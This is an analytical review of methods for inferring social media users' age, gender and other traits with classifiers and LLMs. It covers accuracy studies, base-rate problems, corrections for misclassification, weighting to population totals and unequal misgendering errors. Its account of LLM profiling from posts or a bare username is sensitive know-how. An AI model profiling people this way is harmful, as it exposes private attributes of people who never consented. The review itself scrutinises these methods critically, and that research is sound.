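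| Method | Gender F1 | Gender accuracy | Age F1 | Age accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest answer | 39.2 | 64.4 | 15.9 | 46.8 |
| M3, description and picture | 79.3 | 83.1 | 41.4 | 53.7 |
| Flan-T5, description and tweets | 75.4 | 76.8 | 34.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-3.5, description and tweets | 77.4 | 78.0 | 31.4 | 32.0 |
| Fine-tuned XLM, description and tweets | 86.8 | 88.1 | 60.2 | 66.4 |
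| XLM and M3 combined | 90.8 | 91.9 | 60.0 | 67.2 |

Results differed most for age. GPT-3.5 was much less accurate than a program that always chose the most common age band. Adding tweets to descriptions raised XLM's F1 for age from 33.3 to 60.2.

The comparison favours XLM, which had trained on 17,262 users collected and labelled in the same way as the test users. M3 had no such training and could not use names. A test on German users, whom none of the models had trained on, gives some idea of how much this matters. XLM's age F1 fell to 45.8, still far above M3's 25.9. For gender, XLM scored 74.3 and Flan-T5 80.8, so XLM's lead over the LLMs on Italian gender seems to depend on its Italian training data.

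A larger version of XLM raised the age F1 to 61.1, and adding names, account creation years and follower counts raised it to 63.5. For gender, Lupo and colleagues report an F1 of 93.0 and an accuracy of 90.9 for the larger model. An average F1 over two categories cannot exceed accuracy, so the figures were probably swapped.

Researchers can also accept only predictions to which the model assigns a high probability. Requiring a probability of at least 0.8 raised the gender F1 by about three points and left a little over 10 percent of users unclassified. The same rule raised the age F1 by about five points but left half of the users without a predicted age.

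### Inference without a training set

Fine-tuning needs thousands of labelled users, and usually a new set for each attribute. A researcher can instead prompt an LLM with a user's posts and a question about the attribute, and the model can use its general knowledge to interpret clues that no labelled user has written.

Staab and colleagues give the example of a commuter who complains about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers use this manoeuvre. A word-count classifier could make the connection only if its training data included enough users who mentioned hook turns and were known to live there.

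"Beyond Memorization: Violating Privacy via Inference with Large Language Models" (2023) is the starting point for most later work on inferring personal attributes with LLMs. It used 520 Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments, posted between 2012 and early 2016 in 381 forums where people were likely to reveal personal facts. The researchers labelled eight attributes and rated how certain they were of each label. Unlike the models, they could use search engines and see the forum names.

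They tested nine models on the 1,066 labels of which they were at least "quite certain". GPT-4 was the best, with 85.5 percent of its first guesses correct. The table shows its results by attribute, along with the share of the 520 profiles that had a usable label:

| Attribute | Labels | Share of profiles (%) | GPT-4 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 54 | 97.8 |
| Location | 232 | 45 | 86.2 |
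| Relationship status | 165 | 32 | 91.5 |
| Age | 120 | 23 | 78.3 |
| Education | 115 | 22 | 67.8 |
| Occupation | 74 | 14 | 71.6 |
| Place of birth | 41 | 8 | 92.7 |
| Income | 40 | 8 | 62.5 |

The 78.3 percent accuracy for age applies to fewer than a quarter of the profiles (third column), those in which a person had already found fairly good evidence of the writer's age. It does not measure accuracy on the other profiles, where GPT-4 might have had to guess. The labels are also human inferences, so some of GPT-4's "errors" may have been correct.

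GPT-4 was right 95.2 percent of the time when allowed three guesses. Three guesses at a person's sex will almost always include the right answer, which makes this figure less impressive.

The larger change was in speed and price. Labelling took the researchers about 112 hours. They estimate that an LLM is 240 times faster, which would cut the job to about half an hour, and costs a hundredth as much. The smallest version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, was 51 percent accurate, and the largest was 66 percent accurate.

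Social scientists now routinely use LLMs in this way. *Cutting out the middleman?* (2026) used GPT-4o mini to infer the gender and profession of people who wrote a sample of 42,066 replies to Elon Musk's posts. It treats the answers as approximate signs of how people present themselves, which seems appropriate.

### A username as the only input

An LLM that can browse the web can collect a user's posts itself. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh and three co-authors gave models an X username or profile link and let them look for the account. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 and a browsing version of Llama-3-8B, a small open model.

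The first test used 48 dummy accounts, one for every combination of four age bands, two genders, two political leanings and three socioeconomic levels. GPT-4o wrote 30 tweets for each. Research assistants posted these over 15 days while the accounts were private, waited two days, and then made the accounts public for 24 hours so that the models could find them. X suspended 21 accounts, including all 16 that had no biography, so the researchers could not test how much a biography helps.

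The second test used real people who had given their Twitter usernames and personal details in a 2018 survey. Of 1,901 accounts, 1,384 were still accessible. The table shows accuracy in percent for the way of asking that the researchers chose for their main results:

| Attribute | Dummy accounts: GPT-4o | Dummy: o3 | Dummy: Llama | Survey: GPT-4o | Survey: o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 93 | 93 | 41 | 78 | 79 |
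| Age band | 45 | 31 | 24 | 72 | 90 |
| Socioeconomic level | 52 | 41 | 45 | 88 | 65 |
| Political leaning | 48 | 52 | 52 | 59 | 42 |

Some of the percentages for the dummy accounts, such as 31 and 45 percent, are impossible with 27 accounts but fit 29. The researchers also tried the models on Musk's account and the first author's, and may have included those two in the percentages.

Alizadeh's group suggests that the survey scores are higher because older, genuine accounts contain more evidence. I think the mix of categories is at least as likely an explanation. The dummy accounts were designed to be spread evenly, while most of the survey participants probably fell into the same one or two categories. The study compares its scores with random guessing and not with always choosing the commonest answer, which matters a good deal for two of the attributes:

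- For socioeconomic level, the researchers merged "lower middle", "middle" and "upper middle" class into one category. A model that always answered "middle" might have matched GPT-4o's 88 percent.
- For age, one band ran from 25 to 64, and the median participant was 33 in 2018. Everyone aged 18 to 57 at the time of the survey was in that band by 2025. If the researchers updated the ages, nearly everyone was in one category. If they did not, a model could lose marks for recognising someone's current age.

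The gender result is firmer. About 55 percent of the original participants were women, so 78 or 79 percent is a real improvement on the baseline.

Small changes to the prompt also had large effects. On the survey accounts, o3's accuracy for socioeconomic level ranged from 18 to 65 percent, depending on the wording and on whether the model received a username or a link. The researchers chose the wording after seeing how each version performed on these same users, so the main results probably overstate accuracy slightly.

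The models also gave answers for accounts that X had suspended, where only a name and picture remained. They identified gender about as accurately for these accounts as for live ones, so they were probably relying on names and pictures in both cases. A browsing LLM may therefore add little to a list of first names when inferring gender. The models were not allowed to answer "unknown", so a definite answer did not show that they had found any posts.

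### Attributes that nobody asked for

A language model's embeddings, the numbers it uses to represent text, can contain information about age or gender even if nobody trained the model to predict either. Agarwalla and Sayer tested this in *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026), using more than a million comments from PANDORA, a dataset of comments by Reddit users who had stated personal details in the tags beside their usernames. They converted each comment into an embedding with a small, freely available model, then trained logistic regression and decision trees to predict one attribute at a time within a particular forum.

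They scored each classifier by its lift, which is its average F1 minus the average F1 from always guessing the most common answer. The mean lift was 0.254 for gender, 0.242 for whether a user was under 25, and between 0.204 and 0.226 for four personality traits.

These gains are smaller than they look. In a forum with equal numbers of women and men, always answering "male" gives an average F1 of 0.33, because the score for women is zero. A lift of 0.254 over that would mean a score of about 0.59, less than 0.1 better than the roughly 0.5 expected from tossing a coin. Agarwalla and Sayer had also first searched for promising combinations of forum and attribute, so the averages leave out many combinations that worked badly.

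Even so, a weak signal in one comment can become a strong one over hundreds. Forums about personal finance were good for predicting gender, apparently because people there describe their circumstances, for example by mentioning that they are single men. Forums about feminism, a more obvious place to look, were not especially good.

*Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) found that the numbers an LLM stores internally while processing text also carry information about the author's age. A program predicted the ages of 300 synthetic authors from a tiny sample of these numbers, without access to the authors' comments. Its mean absolute error was 6.56 years, compared with 11.30 years for always guessing the median.

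LLMs also make claims about users that have no basis in the evidence. In *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), models given three facts about a person produced personalised text containing several unsupported claims. Researchers therefore have reason to let a model answer "unknown" and to check how often it does.

### What newer models have changed

GPT-4's results from 2023 are no longer the best available. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) compares GPT-4 with GPT-5 on SynthPAI, a public set of comments by synthetic authors. It also compares Staab's method, which puts everything in one prompt, with a system called AutoProfiler. In AutoProfiler, several LLM agents divide the work of finding clues, planning what to look for, retrieving earlier evidence and checking the conclusions. Accuracy in percent was:

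| Attribute | GPT-4, one prompt | GPT-5, one prompt | GPT-4, AutoProfiler | GPT-5, AutoProfiler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 69.4 | 71.9 | 80.6 | 84.8 |
| Sex | 92.8 | 93.2 | 93.7 | 95.7 |
| Occupation | 73.9 | 78.2 | 95.4 | 97.5 |
| Income | 66.7 | 68.4 | 75.6 | 78.9 |

The newer model improved every score, but the agents appear to have helped more. With GPT-4, AutoProfiler took 30 seconds and cost about 59 cents to profile a Twitter user, while a person took roughly an hour. GPT-5 came out after the data set, so its training data may include some of the comments.

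The agents showed no advantage in a later test. Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *GraphProfiler*, ran both methods with GPT-4o on SynthPAI and scored them by the same rules. Over all eight attributes, the single prompt was right 88.7 percent of the time and AutoProfiler 88.3 percent. The rules were lenient. For example, they accepted any age range that included the true age. Differences in scoring may account for much of the apparent gain from using agents.

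Models from 2026 can still be badly misled by a writer's style. In July 2026, Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each to its writer. The writers were a boy of 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45. Lee picked these answers because they contradict stereotypes, with the most formal one written by the teenager and the most casual by the oldest writer. Random matching would be right a third of the time:

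| Model | Correct matches (%) | Teenager's age estimated correctly without options (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94 | 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63 | 17 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35 | 0 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23 | 0 |

An age estimate in the last column counted as correct if it was within three years of 17 or gave a range that included 17. Even Claude Fable 5 usually got the age wrong, so its success at matching must have depended partly on ruling out the other two writers. GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 reported average confidence of 86 and 88 percent but were right less than a third of the time, so an LLM's stated confidence is a poor way to filter out wrong answers.

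Lee ran more than 1,000 sessions, all using the same three texts. The results therefore show that the mistake happens, but not how often it would happen on social media, where many teenagers write in a way typical of their age.

Base rates can make accuracy figures misleading in newer studies too. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) had LLMs guess authors' race from the text of their posts. Claude was 79 percent accurate, but guessing "White" every time would have scored the same, because 79 percent of the authors were White. It recognised 96 percent of White authors and did about as well as chance on everyone else. The other companies' models refused too often to be scored, whereas the browsing models in Alizadeh's study never refused.

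Several of the weaker results from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-3.5's failure to predict age in the Italian test and Llama-3-8B's failure to predict gender, are poor guides to current LLMs. None of these studies repeated the Italian test with a model from 2026, so it is not yet known whether an LLM without fine-tuning would now beat XLM on age.

### Are the test users realistic?

Most of these scores come from people who are unusually easy to profile. Staab's group chose forums where people reveal personal facts. The 383 users in the occupation test by Davoudi and colleagues were verified and had more than 500 followers, a profile description and at least 200 original tweets. AutoProfiler's 220 Twitter users were verified public figures, academics and doctoral students, and its 250 Reddit users were highly active. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* acknowledges that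 neither group is typical.

Testing a model only on users who give clear clues to their age could overstate its accuracy across all users. Suppose that 23 percent of users give such clues, as in Staab's profiles, and that the model correctly infers the age of 78 percent of them. If it does so for 40 percent of the others (an invented figure), its overall accuracy is about 49 percent.

Staab's group did not release its Reddit data because the profiles are sensitive. *SPARC* (2026) describes SynthPAI as a public alternative. LLM agents with invented profiles wrote its roughly 7,800 comments, so, as with Alizadeh's dummy accounts, the comments may reflect stereotypes that the tested models share. However, according to *SPARC*, SynthPAI's creators checked that their conclusions held on real data.

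Alizadeh's gender results support the suspicion. Both GPT models scored 93 percent on dummy accounts written to fit a profile and 78 or 79 percent on real people's accounts, even though the real accounts were older and presumably contained far more posts. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were so few dummy accounts.

The best evidence that LLMs can profile some real people very accurately comes from Khan and colleagues, who also tested 208 real users from PANDORA. They removed comments that directly stated the answer. The single-prompt method was still right 92.1 percent of the time for age and sex. Their own system was right 84.6 percent of the time, close to its 86.7 percent for the eight attributes in SynthPAI.

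But those users had written about 450 comments each, compared with 26 for the average SynthPAI author, and had chosen to display their age or sex beside their names. The useful evidence also came from very few comments. The system typically cited about 3 percent of a user's comments, or around 12 out of 450, to support an answer. GPT-4o was right 51.9 percent of the time when it received only the cited comments, compared with 7.5 percent when it received the same number of random ones. Someone who has posted only ten times may not have written any such comments.

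## From individual guesses to population estimates

Social scientists who infer users' age or gender usually want to describe a group rather than individual users. They want to know what share of the people in a discussion are women or young, as Liu and colleagues put it, or what a whole country thinks. Estimating what a country thinks also requires weighting users by their inferred demographics, because a platform's users are not a random sample of any country.

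The classifier puts some users in the wrong group, and the platform's users would differ from the population even if every label were right. Both errors affect the results, and correcting one does not correct the other.

### Correcting for misclassified users

Suppose that 30 percent of a sample of 1,000 users are women, and that a classifier is right for 85 percent of each gender (invented figures):

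| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the sample | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Labelled "female" | 255 | 105 | 360 |
| Labelled "male" | 45 | 595 | 640 |

Counting the labels gives 36 percent women. The classifier is equally accurate for both genders, but there are more men to misclassify, so the mistakes don't cancel out. They would cancel only if half of the users were women.

If p is the true share of women, then

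share labelled "female" = 0.85 × p + 0.15 × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (share labelled "female" − 0.15) ÷ (0.85 − 0.15)

which is (0.36 − 0.15) ÷ 0.70, or 30 percent. The formula needs only the two rates at which the classifier labels women and men "female", and a researcher can estimate both from test users.

A larger sample does not remove the need for this correction. Berry, Sirianni and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating group properties in online social networks with a classifier*, simulated networks in which 20 percent of people belonged to a minority and the classifier mislabeled 20 percent of each group. The minority appeared to make up around 30 percent. Increasing the sample from 1,000 to 3,000 people hardly changed the error.

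The correction makes estimates less precise, because dividing by 0.70 also magnifies chance variation. It multiplies the variance by 1 ÷ 0.70², so the researcher needs about twice as many users for the same precision. If the classifier is right 60 percent of the time, the divisor is 0.20 and the researcher needs 25 times as many. Berry's group also assumes that the error rates are known exactly, but a small test set gives only rough estimates of them.

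### When the error rates change

The correction fails if the classifier's error rates in the new sample differ from those in the test data. Suppose the new sample comes from a discussion in which men write more like the women in the test data, and the classifier labels 25 percent of the men "female" instead of 15 percent. It then labels 43 percent of the sample "female", and the formula gives 40 percent women instead of the correct 30.

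The correction can even make the estimate worse. If the classifier mislabels only 5 percent of the men in the new sample, counting the labels gives 29 percent, which is almost right, but the formula changes this to 20 percent.

González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) explain in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* that the formula works even if the share of women differs between the test data and the new sample, as long as the women in both have the same mix of features, and so do the men. Sampling more men than women is therefore harmless, but Berry's group points out that sampling mainly men who own cars causes errors if the classifier uses car ownership as a clue. Changes to the platform can also break the condition. González and colleagues give the example of Twitter raising its limit from 140 to 280 characters in 2017, which made longer tweets more likely from everyone.

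An alternative is to average the classifier's probabilities instead of counting its labels, so that a user with a 60 percent probability of being a woman adds 0.6 to the count of women. This works if each probability is still right in the new sample, but a change in the share of women makes them wrong. If the classifier in the example was trained on equal numbers of women and men, 85 percent of the users it labelled "female" in that data were women, as were 15 percent of those it labelled "male". Applying these probabilities to the new sample gives 0.36 × 0.85 + 0.64 × 0.15, or 40 percent, which is worse than the 36 percent from counting labels.

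The formula and the averaging method therefore suit different kinds of change, and a researcher without labels for the new sample can't easily tell which kind has occurred. None of the methods that González and colleagues tested worked well for every kind they simulated. The safest course, which Berry's group recommends, is to draw the sample first and then label a random part of it to measure the error rates. This takes more work than reusing an old test set, and the new labels have to be accurate.

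### Weighting to population totals

Even perfect labels would leave the second error, the unrepresentative platform. The usual remedy is post-stratification, which weights each group by its share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Suppose that women make up half of the population, and that 60 percent of women and 40 percent of men support some policy:

| | Share of sample | Share of population | Weight | Support |
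|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 30% | 50% | 1.67 | 60% |
| Men | 70% | 50% | 0.71 | 40% |

Without weights, support in the sample is 46 percent. With them it is 50 percent, the correct figure for the population.

Misclassification undoes part of this gain. Of the 360 users labelled "female", 105 are men, so support among them is only 54.2 percent. Support among users labelled "male" is 41.4 percent. Weighting the two labelled groups equally gives an estimate of 47.8 percent, which removes less than half of the original error. Knowing the true share of women does not solve this, because the researcher still does not know which users are mislabelled.

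Post-stratification also assumes that users have the same opinions as people of the same gender who aren't on the platform. If women on Twitter are more political than other women, for example, weighting by gender won't correct for the difference.

### Estimating who is on Twitter

Wang and colleagues tried to learn the weights by comparing Twitter users with population figures from the 2011 census. They took users from a random 10 percent of tweets posted between September 2015 and January 2016, and estimated each user's location from their connections. This left 3.2 million users in small regions of 30 European countries. Their profile-based classifier, M3, estimated gender and age band and identified organisations.

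Wang and colleagues wanted to estimate the inclusion probability, which is the chance that a person of a given age and gender is in the Twitter sample. Suppose, using invented figures, that the sample includes one in 50 young men and one in 400 older women. Each young man in the sample then represents 50 people and each older woman represents 400, so a region with 200 such men and 50 such women in the sample would have 10,000 young men and 20,000 older women. The researchers used regression to find the multipliers (50 and 400 in this example) that best reproduced the regions' known populations. The multipliers could differ between countries.

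To test the method, they left out one region at a time and predicted its population. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the true population:

| Information used | Average error (%) |
|---|---|
| Total number of Twitter users | 88 |
| Users by gender alone or by age alone | about 60 |
| Users by age and gender together | 54 |
| The same, with census counts by age and gender, on a logarithmic scale | 33 |

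Inferred demographics clearly helped. The last improvement is harder to interpret because the final model differed in several ways. It used more detailed census data and a logarithmic scale, and it allowed inclusion probabilities to vary between regions of the same country. Removing organisations made little difference overall, though it mattered more in large cities.

An average error of 33 percent is still large, although the error was below 10 percent in many regions. The gap of about five years between the census and the tweets may account for some of the error. When the group left out a whole country, the best model's error rose to 81 percent, so multipliers learned in some countries work poorly in others.

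The test evaluated estimates of regional population, which researchers rarely need because the census already provides those figures. It did not check whether weighted tweets reflect public opinion. Accurate totals also do not prove that the labels were right. If M3 regularly put 45-year-olds in the band for people in their thirties, the regression could compensate by adjusting the multipliers.

### Weights that made predictions worse

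A more practical test is whether weighting helps predict something other than population. In *Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media*, Giorgi, Lynn and colleagues (2019) used the words of 6.06 million Twitter users to predict four health measures in US counties, including deaths from heart disease and life satisfaction. They inferred each user's age and gender with the lexica from Sap's group, and income and education with other language models. They then weighted the users to match each county's census figures.

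Without weights, predicted and actual values had an average correlation of 0.640. This rose slightly to 0.641 with weighting by gender and 0.648 with weighting by education, but fell to 0.599 with weighting by income and 0.487 with weighting by age. Weighting by all four attributes gave 0.541 with raking, a standard method that adjusts the weights for one attribute at a time until the weighted sample matches the census on all of them.

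Giorgi and colleagues blame two problems. One is that the age estimates were too close to the average in the lexicon's training data. The typical county's Twitter users had an estimated median age of 22.1, while national survey figures implied about 28.8. As a result, very few users seemed old, and those few received very large weights.

Some counties also had only about 100 users. If only one of them is labelled as over 65, but 15 percent of the county's population is, that user's words count 15 times, and a wrong label can distort the county's estimate.

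The group stretched the estimates to match the survey figures and merged categories that contained too few users. It also added a few imaginary users with the same make-up as the county's population. With ten of these, 1.5 would be over 65, so the over-65 share would rise from 1 percent to 2.5 ÷ 110, or 2.3 percent, and the old user's weight would fall from 15 to 6.6.

With these changes, weighting raised the predictions' share of explained variation by an average of 17.8 percent. For life satisfaction, the share rose 53 percent, from about 0.20 to 0.30. These gains are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the settings that worked best on the same four measures. The best versions weighted by income, sometimes with education, and not by age or gender.

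Weights may make a sample more representative without improving predictions based on it, because a model trained on county health data can learn to allow for a bias that is similar across counties.

### A poll without respondents

LLMs can now do the labelling for a whole opinion poll. In *PoSSUM* (Cerina, 2025), GPT-4o read the profiles and posts of about 1,050 X users in October 2024 and inferred their demographics, their 2020 vote and their choice in that year's US presidential election. A statistical model then estimated support for each candidate in every combination of state, age, sex, race, income and past vote, and weighted each estimate by the number of people in that group.

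The poll picked the right winner in 50 of 51 contests (the states and Washington, D.C.), missing only Nevada. That is only five more than repeating each state's 2020 result would have gotten right, and the model used those results as an input. Its estimates of the margin between the two main candidates had a typical error of 7.3 percentage points overall and about 3 points in the seven swing states. Most of the error came from states that were not close. The ranges that should have contained 90 percent of the true margins contained 61 percent, so they greatly understated the uncertainty.

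### Homophily measured with predicted labels

Estimates of who connects with whom are more easily distorted by classification errors than estimates of group size, because both people in a pair must be labeled correctly. Suppose a network has equal numbers of women and men, and 70 percent of each gender's links are to the same gender. If a classifier is right for 85 percent of users and its errors are independent, it labels both people correctly in only 72 percent of pairs. About 60 percent of links will then appear to join people of the same gender.

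A correction like the one for group sizes could recover the 70 percent, but only if the errors are independent. In practice, they often cluster. *Going beyond accuracy* (Berry, Sirianni and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a classifier that labels everyone called Leslie a woman. If most Leslies in one community are men, the classifier's mistakes will be concentrated among people who know each other. Errors may also be more common among people with many connections, where each error affects many pairs.

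Berry, Sirianni and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating Homophily in Social Networks Using Dyadic Predictions*, showed that a classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to the bias in estimates based on its predictions. They simulated networks of 4,000 people and trained several classifiers on 500 labelled people. One classifier was 85.9 percent accurate and underestimated homophily by about 7.5 percent on average, while another was 86.7 percent accurate and underestimated it by about 2.5 percent.

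The bias disappeared when people in the simulation chose their connections by the feature that the classifier could see, instead of by the hidden attribute. Real people may do both. Berry and colleagues recommend drawing a random sample of connections, labelling both people in each, and training a model to predict whether both belong to the group. This removes the bias but can give imprecise estimates when homophily is weak. If labelling pairs is impractical, a researcher can predict each person's group separately for each connection, using information about both people. The resulting estimates were still biased, but less than those from an ordinary classifier.

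### Estimates without stored labels

If researchers need only totals, they may not need to keep anyone's inferred age or gender. *LeQua@CLEF2022* (2021), which describes a competition in estimating group sizes, argues that many applications need only each group's share, not individual labels. A program can label a user, add one to the right total and delete the label. The post-stratification example needs only four totals: the numbers of users labelled "female" and "male", and the number of supporters in each group.

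This is a good reason not to store labels, but researchers still have to make them. According to Berry's 2018 paper, methods that estimate group shares directly usually do worse than classifying individuals and correcting the total. Measuring the error rates also requires some users whose true attributes are known. Once the labels are deleted, nobody can check whether the classifier made more mistakes for some groups than for others, unless the researchers measured this beforehand.

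Totals can also reveal individual labels if the groups are small. The categories that Giorgi and colleagues used for age, gender, income and education allow 440 combinations, while some counties had about 100 users. Most combinations in such a county would contain nobody, and many of the rest would contain one person. Merging small categories, which the researchers did to improve accuracy, would also reduce this risk in a published table. They withheld all individual estimates and planned to release only average word use by county.

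Deleting labels protects users less if researchers publish the list of accounts, which they often do to let others repeat their work. The models in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* needed only a username to make a new guess.

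## Gender categories, social identity and unequal errors

The corrections for population estimates assume that every user has one true gender, which a classifier gets either right or wrong. Many sociolinguists dispute this. They see language as something people use to present themselves to an audience, and gender as only one part of what they present. On this view, a woman whose tweets "sound male" writes in a way that doesn't fit the classifier's two categories, and her tweets aren't misleading evidence about a hidden fact.

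### What word lists leave out

Gender classifiers often work well. In *Gender identity and lexical variation in social media* (2014), Bamman, Eisenstein and Schnoebelen built one that was 88.0 percent accurate, but they object when researchers list the most predictive words and conclude that women write to involve people and men write to inform them. A study that starts with two categories can only find differences between those two, so its results will always seem to show that they were the right ones.

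Herring and Paolillo's earlier study of blogs shows how such lists can mislead. Women used more of the words thought to signal involvement, and men used more of those thought to convey information. But women more often wrote diaries, while men more often wrote blogs that linked to other sites. The differences disappeared among blogs of the same kind, so the words were evidence of the kind of blog and only indirectly of the author's gender.

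Averages can also hide groups that show the opposite pattern. In a high school studied by Eckert and McConnell-Ginet, girls spoke more standard English than boys overall, but the least standard speakers were a group of rebellious girls.

A classifier that recognises diaries can still often predict gender correctly if women write most diaries. But its errors about women will tend to be concentrated among those whose blogs are not diaries.

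### Styles that cross the gender divide

Bamman's group collected 9.2 million tweets by 14,464 US users from the first half of 2011 and assigned each user a gender from their first name. Each user had exchanged public messages with between four and 100 contacts. The researchers then took equal numbers of women and men and, without using gender, had a program sort these users into 20 clusters by the words they used.

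Of the 17 clusters with at least 100 members, 14 were at least 60 percent female or male, so style and gender are clearly related. But several clusters contradicted the averages for women and men. The table gives uses per 100 words, with the clusters described by their most typical words:

| Users | Women (%) | Abbreviations and emoticons | Swearing and other taboo words |
|---|---|---|---|
| All women | 100 | 4.28 | 0.47 |
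| All men | 0 | 2.99 | 0.69 |
| Recipes and blogging | 89.6 | 3.27 | 0.14 |
| Film and television | 63.0 | 1.84 | 0.52 |
| Features of African-American English | 26.2 | 5.95 | 2.32 |
| Software development | 14.6 | 1.51 | 0.34 |
| Sport | 10.6 | 1.60 | 0.36 |

On average, women used more abbreviations and emoticons than men. But the mostly female film and television cluster used fewer than the average man, and the mostly male cluster with features of African-American English used more than the average woman. The software and sport clusters were overwhelmingly male but swore less than the average woman.

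The mostly female clusters included 1,242 men, and the mostly male ones included 1,052 women. Together, these men and women made up about 18 percent of the users in the 17 clusters.

People whose language was atypical of their gender also had a smaller share of contacts of their own gender. On average, 58 percent of a woman's contacts were women. The share was 77 percent for the tenth of women whose language the classifier rated most female, and 40 percent for the tenth it rated least female. For men, the average share of male contacts was 67 percent, rising to 78 percent for those with the most male language and falling to 49 percent for those with the least.

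Wrong labels could produce some of this pattern. A man with a woman's name would be counted as a woman with masculine language and mostly male contacts. But to explain the whole drop from 58 to 40 percent, such men would have to make up about 72 percent of the users labeled as women who had the least female language, or 7 percent of all users labeled as women. That seems unlikely, because the typical user's name belonged to one gender 99.6 percent of the time.

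The cause is less clear. Bamman's group favours the explanation that people adapt their language to the people they talk to. Occupation could also explain both facts, since a woman who develops software may write about software and have mostly male colleagues.

### The guessing game

Nguyen's group studied the same question by having people guess. *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard* describes an online game launched on the TweetGenie website in May 2013. Players saw 20 to 40 tweets by one of 200 Dutch users, with names and links replaced, and guessed the user's sex and age. They then saw the correct answer, the program's guess and other players' guesses. After removing implausible guesses and repeat sessions, the researchers had 41,989 guesses, or about 210 per Twitter user.

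Most players guessed the wrong sex for 32 users, 16 men and 16 women. The researchers' program was also wrong about 21 of them. The researchers conclude that 10.5 to 16 percent of Dutch Twitter users do not write in a way that people associate with their sex. One of the 32 was a 16-year-old boy who wrote "lalaloveya" and typed hearts. Of the 181 players who judged him, 77 percent thought he was a girl. Most of the friends he talked to on Twitter were female.

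The 16 percent includes people whose gender players found hard to judge. A woman of 40 who joked about the Dutch cabinet counts as an error because just under half of players (46 percent) recognised her as a woman. With a sample of 200 users, the true figure could be anywhere from about 11 to 21 percent. Players relied on stereotypes, as Flekova's crowd workers did, so the figure measures how often writers defy readers' expectations.

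The share of people who answered "female" varied across the whole range from user to user, with considerable overlap between the sexes. If women and men wrote in two distinct ways, nearly everyone would have answered "male" for one group of users and "female" for the other.

The players' average guess about age was off by 4.8 years, and the error grew steeply with the user's age. They overestimated the age of the youngest users and underestimated it from the late twenties onwards. Older women were also harder to recognise as women, perhaps because they drew less attention to their gender.

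### Why atypical users are not random noise

Regular players guessed a user's sex correctly 71 percent of the time. If every guess had an independent 71 percent chance of being right, the majority of 210 guesses would almost never be wrong. But the majority was wrong about 32 users, so players must have been misjudging the same people.

Such errors can make homophily look stronger than it is, whereas independent errors make it look weaker. Among the tenth of women in Bamman's data who used the least female language, 40 percent of contacts were women. If a classifier labels these women as men but labels their contacts correctly, 60 percent of their contacts will appear to share their gender, and the women will be wrongly counted as evidence of homophily.

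Treating these users as noise also removes people a study may most need. For example, a researcher studying how women fare in male-dominated discussions would lose many of the women who have adapted to those discussions.

### Who gets the wrong label

A classifier that can only answer "male" or "female" is wrong about every non-binary person, however much evidence it has. Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023) measured this in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, using a survey of 19,924 people who had written social science articles. Genderize.io, a commercial service that infers gender from names, was wrong for 4.6 percent of respondents overall, but for all 139 non-binary respondents and 57 percent of transgender ones. Most of the transgender people it mislabelled were also non-binary. Excluding non-binary respondents leaves, by the survey's figures,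 about four errors among roughly 46 transgender women and men, too few to give a reliable rate.

The service was wrong about women 3.5 times as often as about men. It misgendered 43 percent of Chinese women and 13 percent of Chinese men. Some differences are harder to explain. For example, among respondents who were not transgender, the service was wrong 60 percent more often about people with disabilities than about people without them.

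*Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) cites the study for overall error rates of 4.6 to 86 percent across gender and race tools, but 86 percent was the accuracy of the best race tool. The paper is still right on the more important point that researchers cannot put limits on the error in a new setting without self-reported data from that setting.

X's own system for assigning gender to users shows differences similar to those found with academics' names. Fosch-Villaronga, Mut-Piña and colleagues (2025), in *User perceptions of misgendering algorithms*, surveyed X users in November 2023. Those who had not told X their gender looked up the one X had assigned to them. The assigned gender was wrong for 13 percent of women and 7 percent of men, and for 18 percent of people who were not straight and 5 percent of straight people. It was wrong for 40 percent of the 86 people whose gender expression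 the researchers classed as non-cisgender. Some of the paper's other counts do not add up, and participants came from a paid survey site, so the exact rates are uncertain.

One respondent suspected that X had labelled them male because they posted mainly about research and politics. Among respondents with an opinion either way, about three-quarters disagreed that the platform should assume their gender. Lockhart and colleagues also cite research linking misgendering to poorer health, and evidence that people find it more harmful when an algorithm does it than when a person does.

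Adding a non-binary category would not solve the problem. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 of 1,000 users are non-binary, and that a classifier labels six of them correctly but also labels 5 percent of women and men as non-binary. It would apply that label to about 56 people, about 50 of them wrongly. Researchers have also done little to build such classifiers. *Auditing Gender Analyzers on Text Data* (2023) found that earlier work on inferring gender from text had treated it as binary.

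### Rare names, dialects and local knowledge

Any list of names depends on who is in its source. *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* used first names from US mortgage applications, which over-represented white people and under-represented Black and Hispanic people. A program trained on such a list learns less about the names of people who seldom apply for mortgages.

Dialects can cause similar errors in text. A classifier trained mainly on users among whom abbreviations signal a female author may mislabel men who use many abbreviations as women, such as those in Bamman's cluster with features of African-American English. Enough examples from such men would let it learn other clues, but a small or selective training set may have too few.

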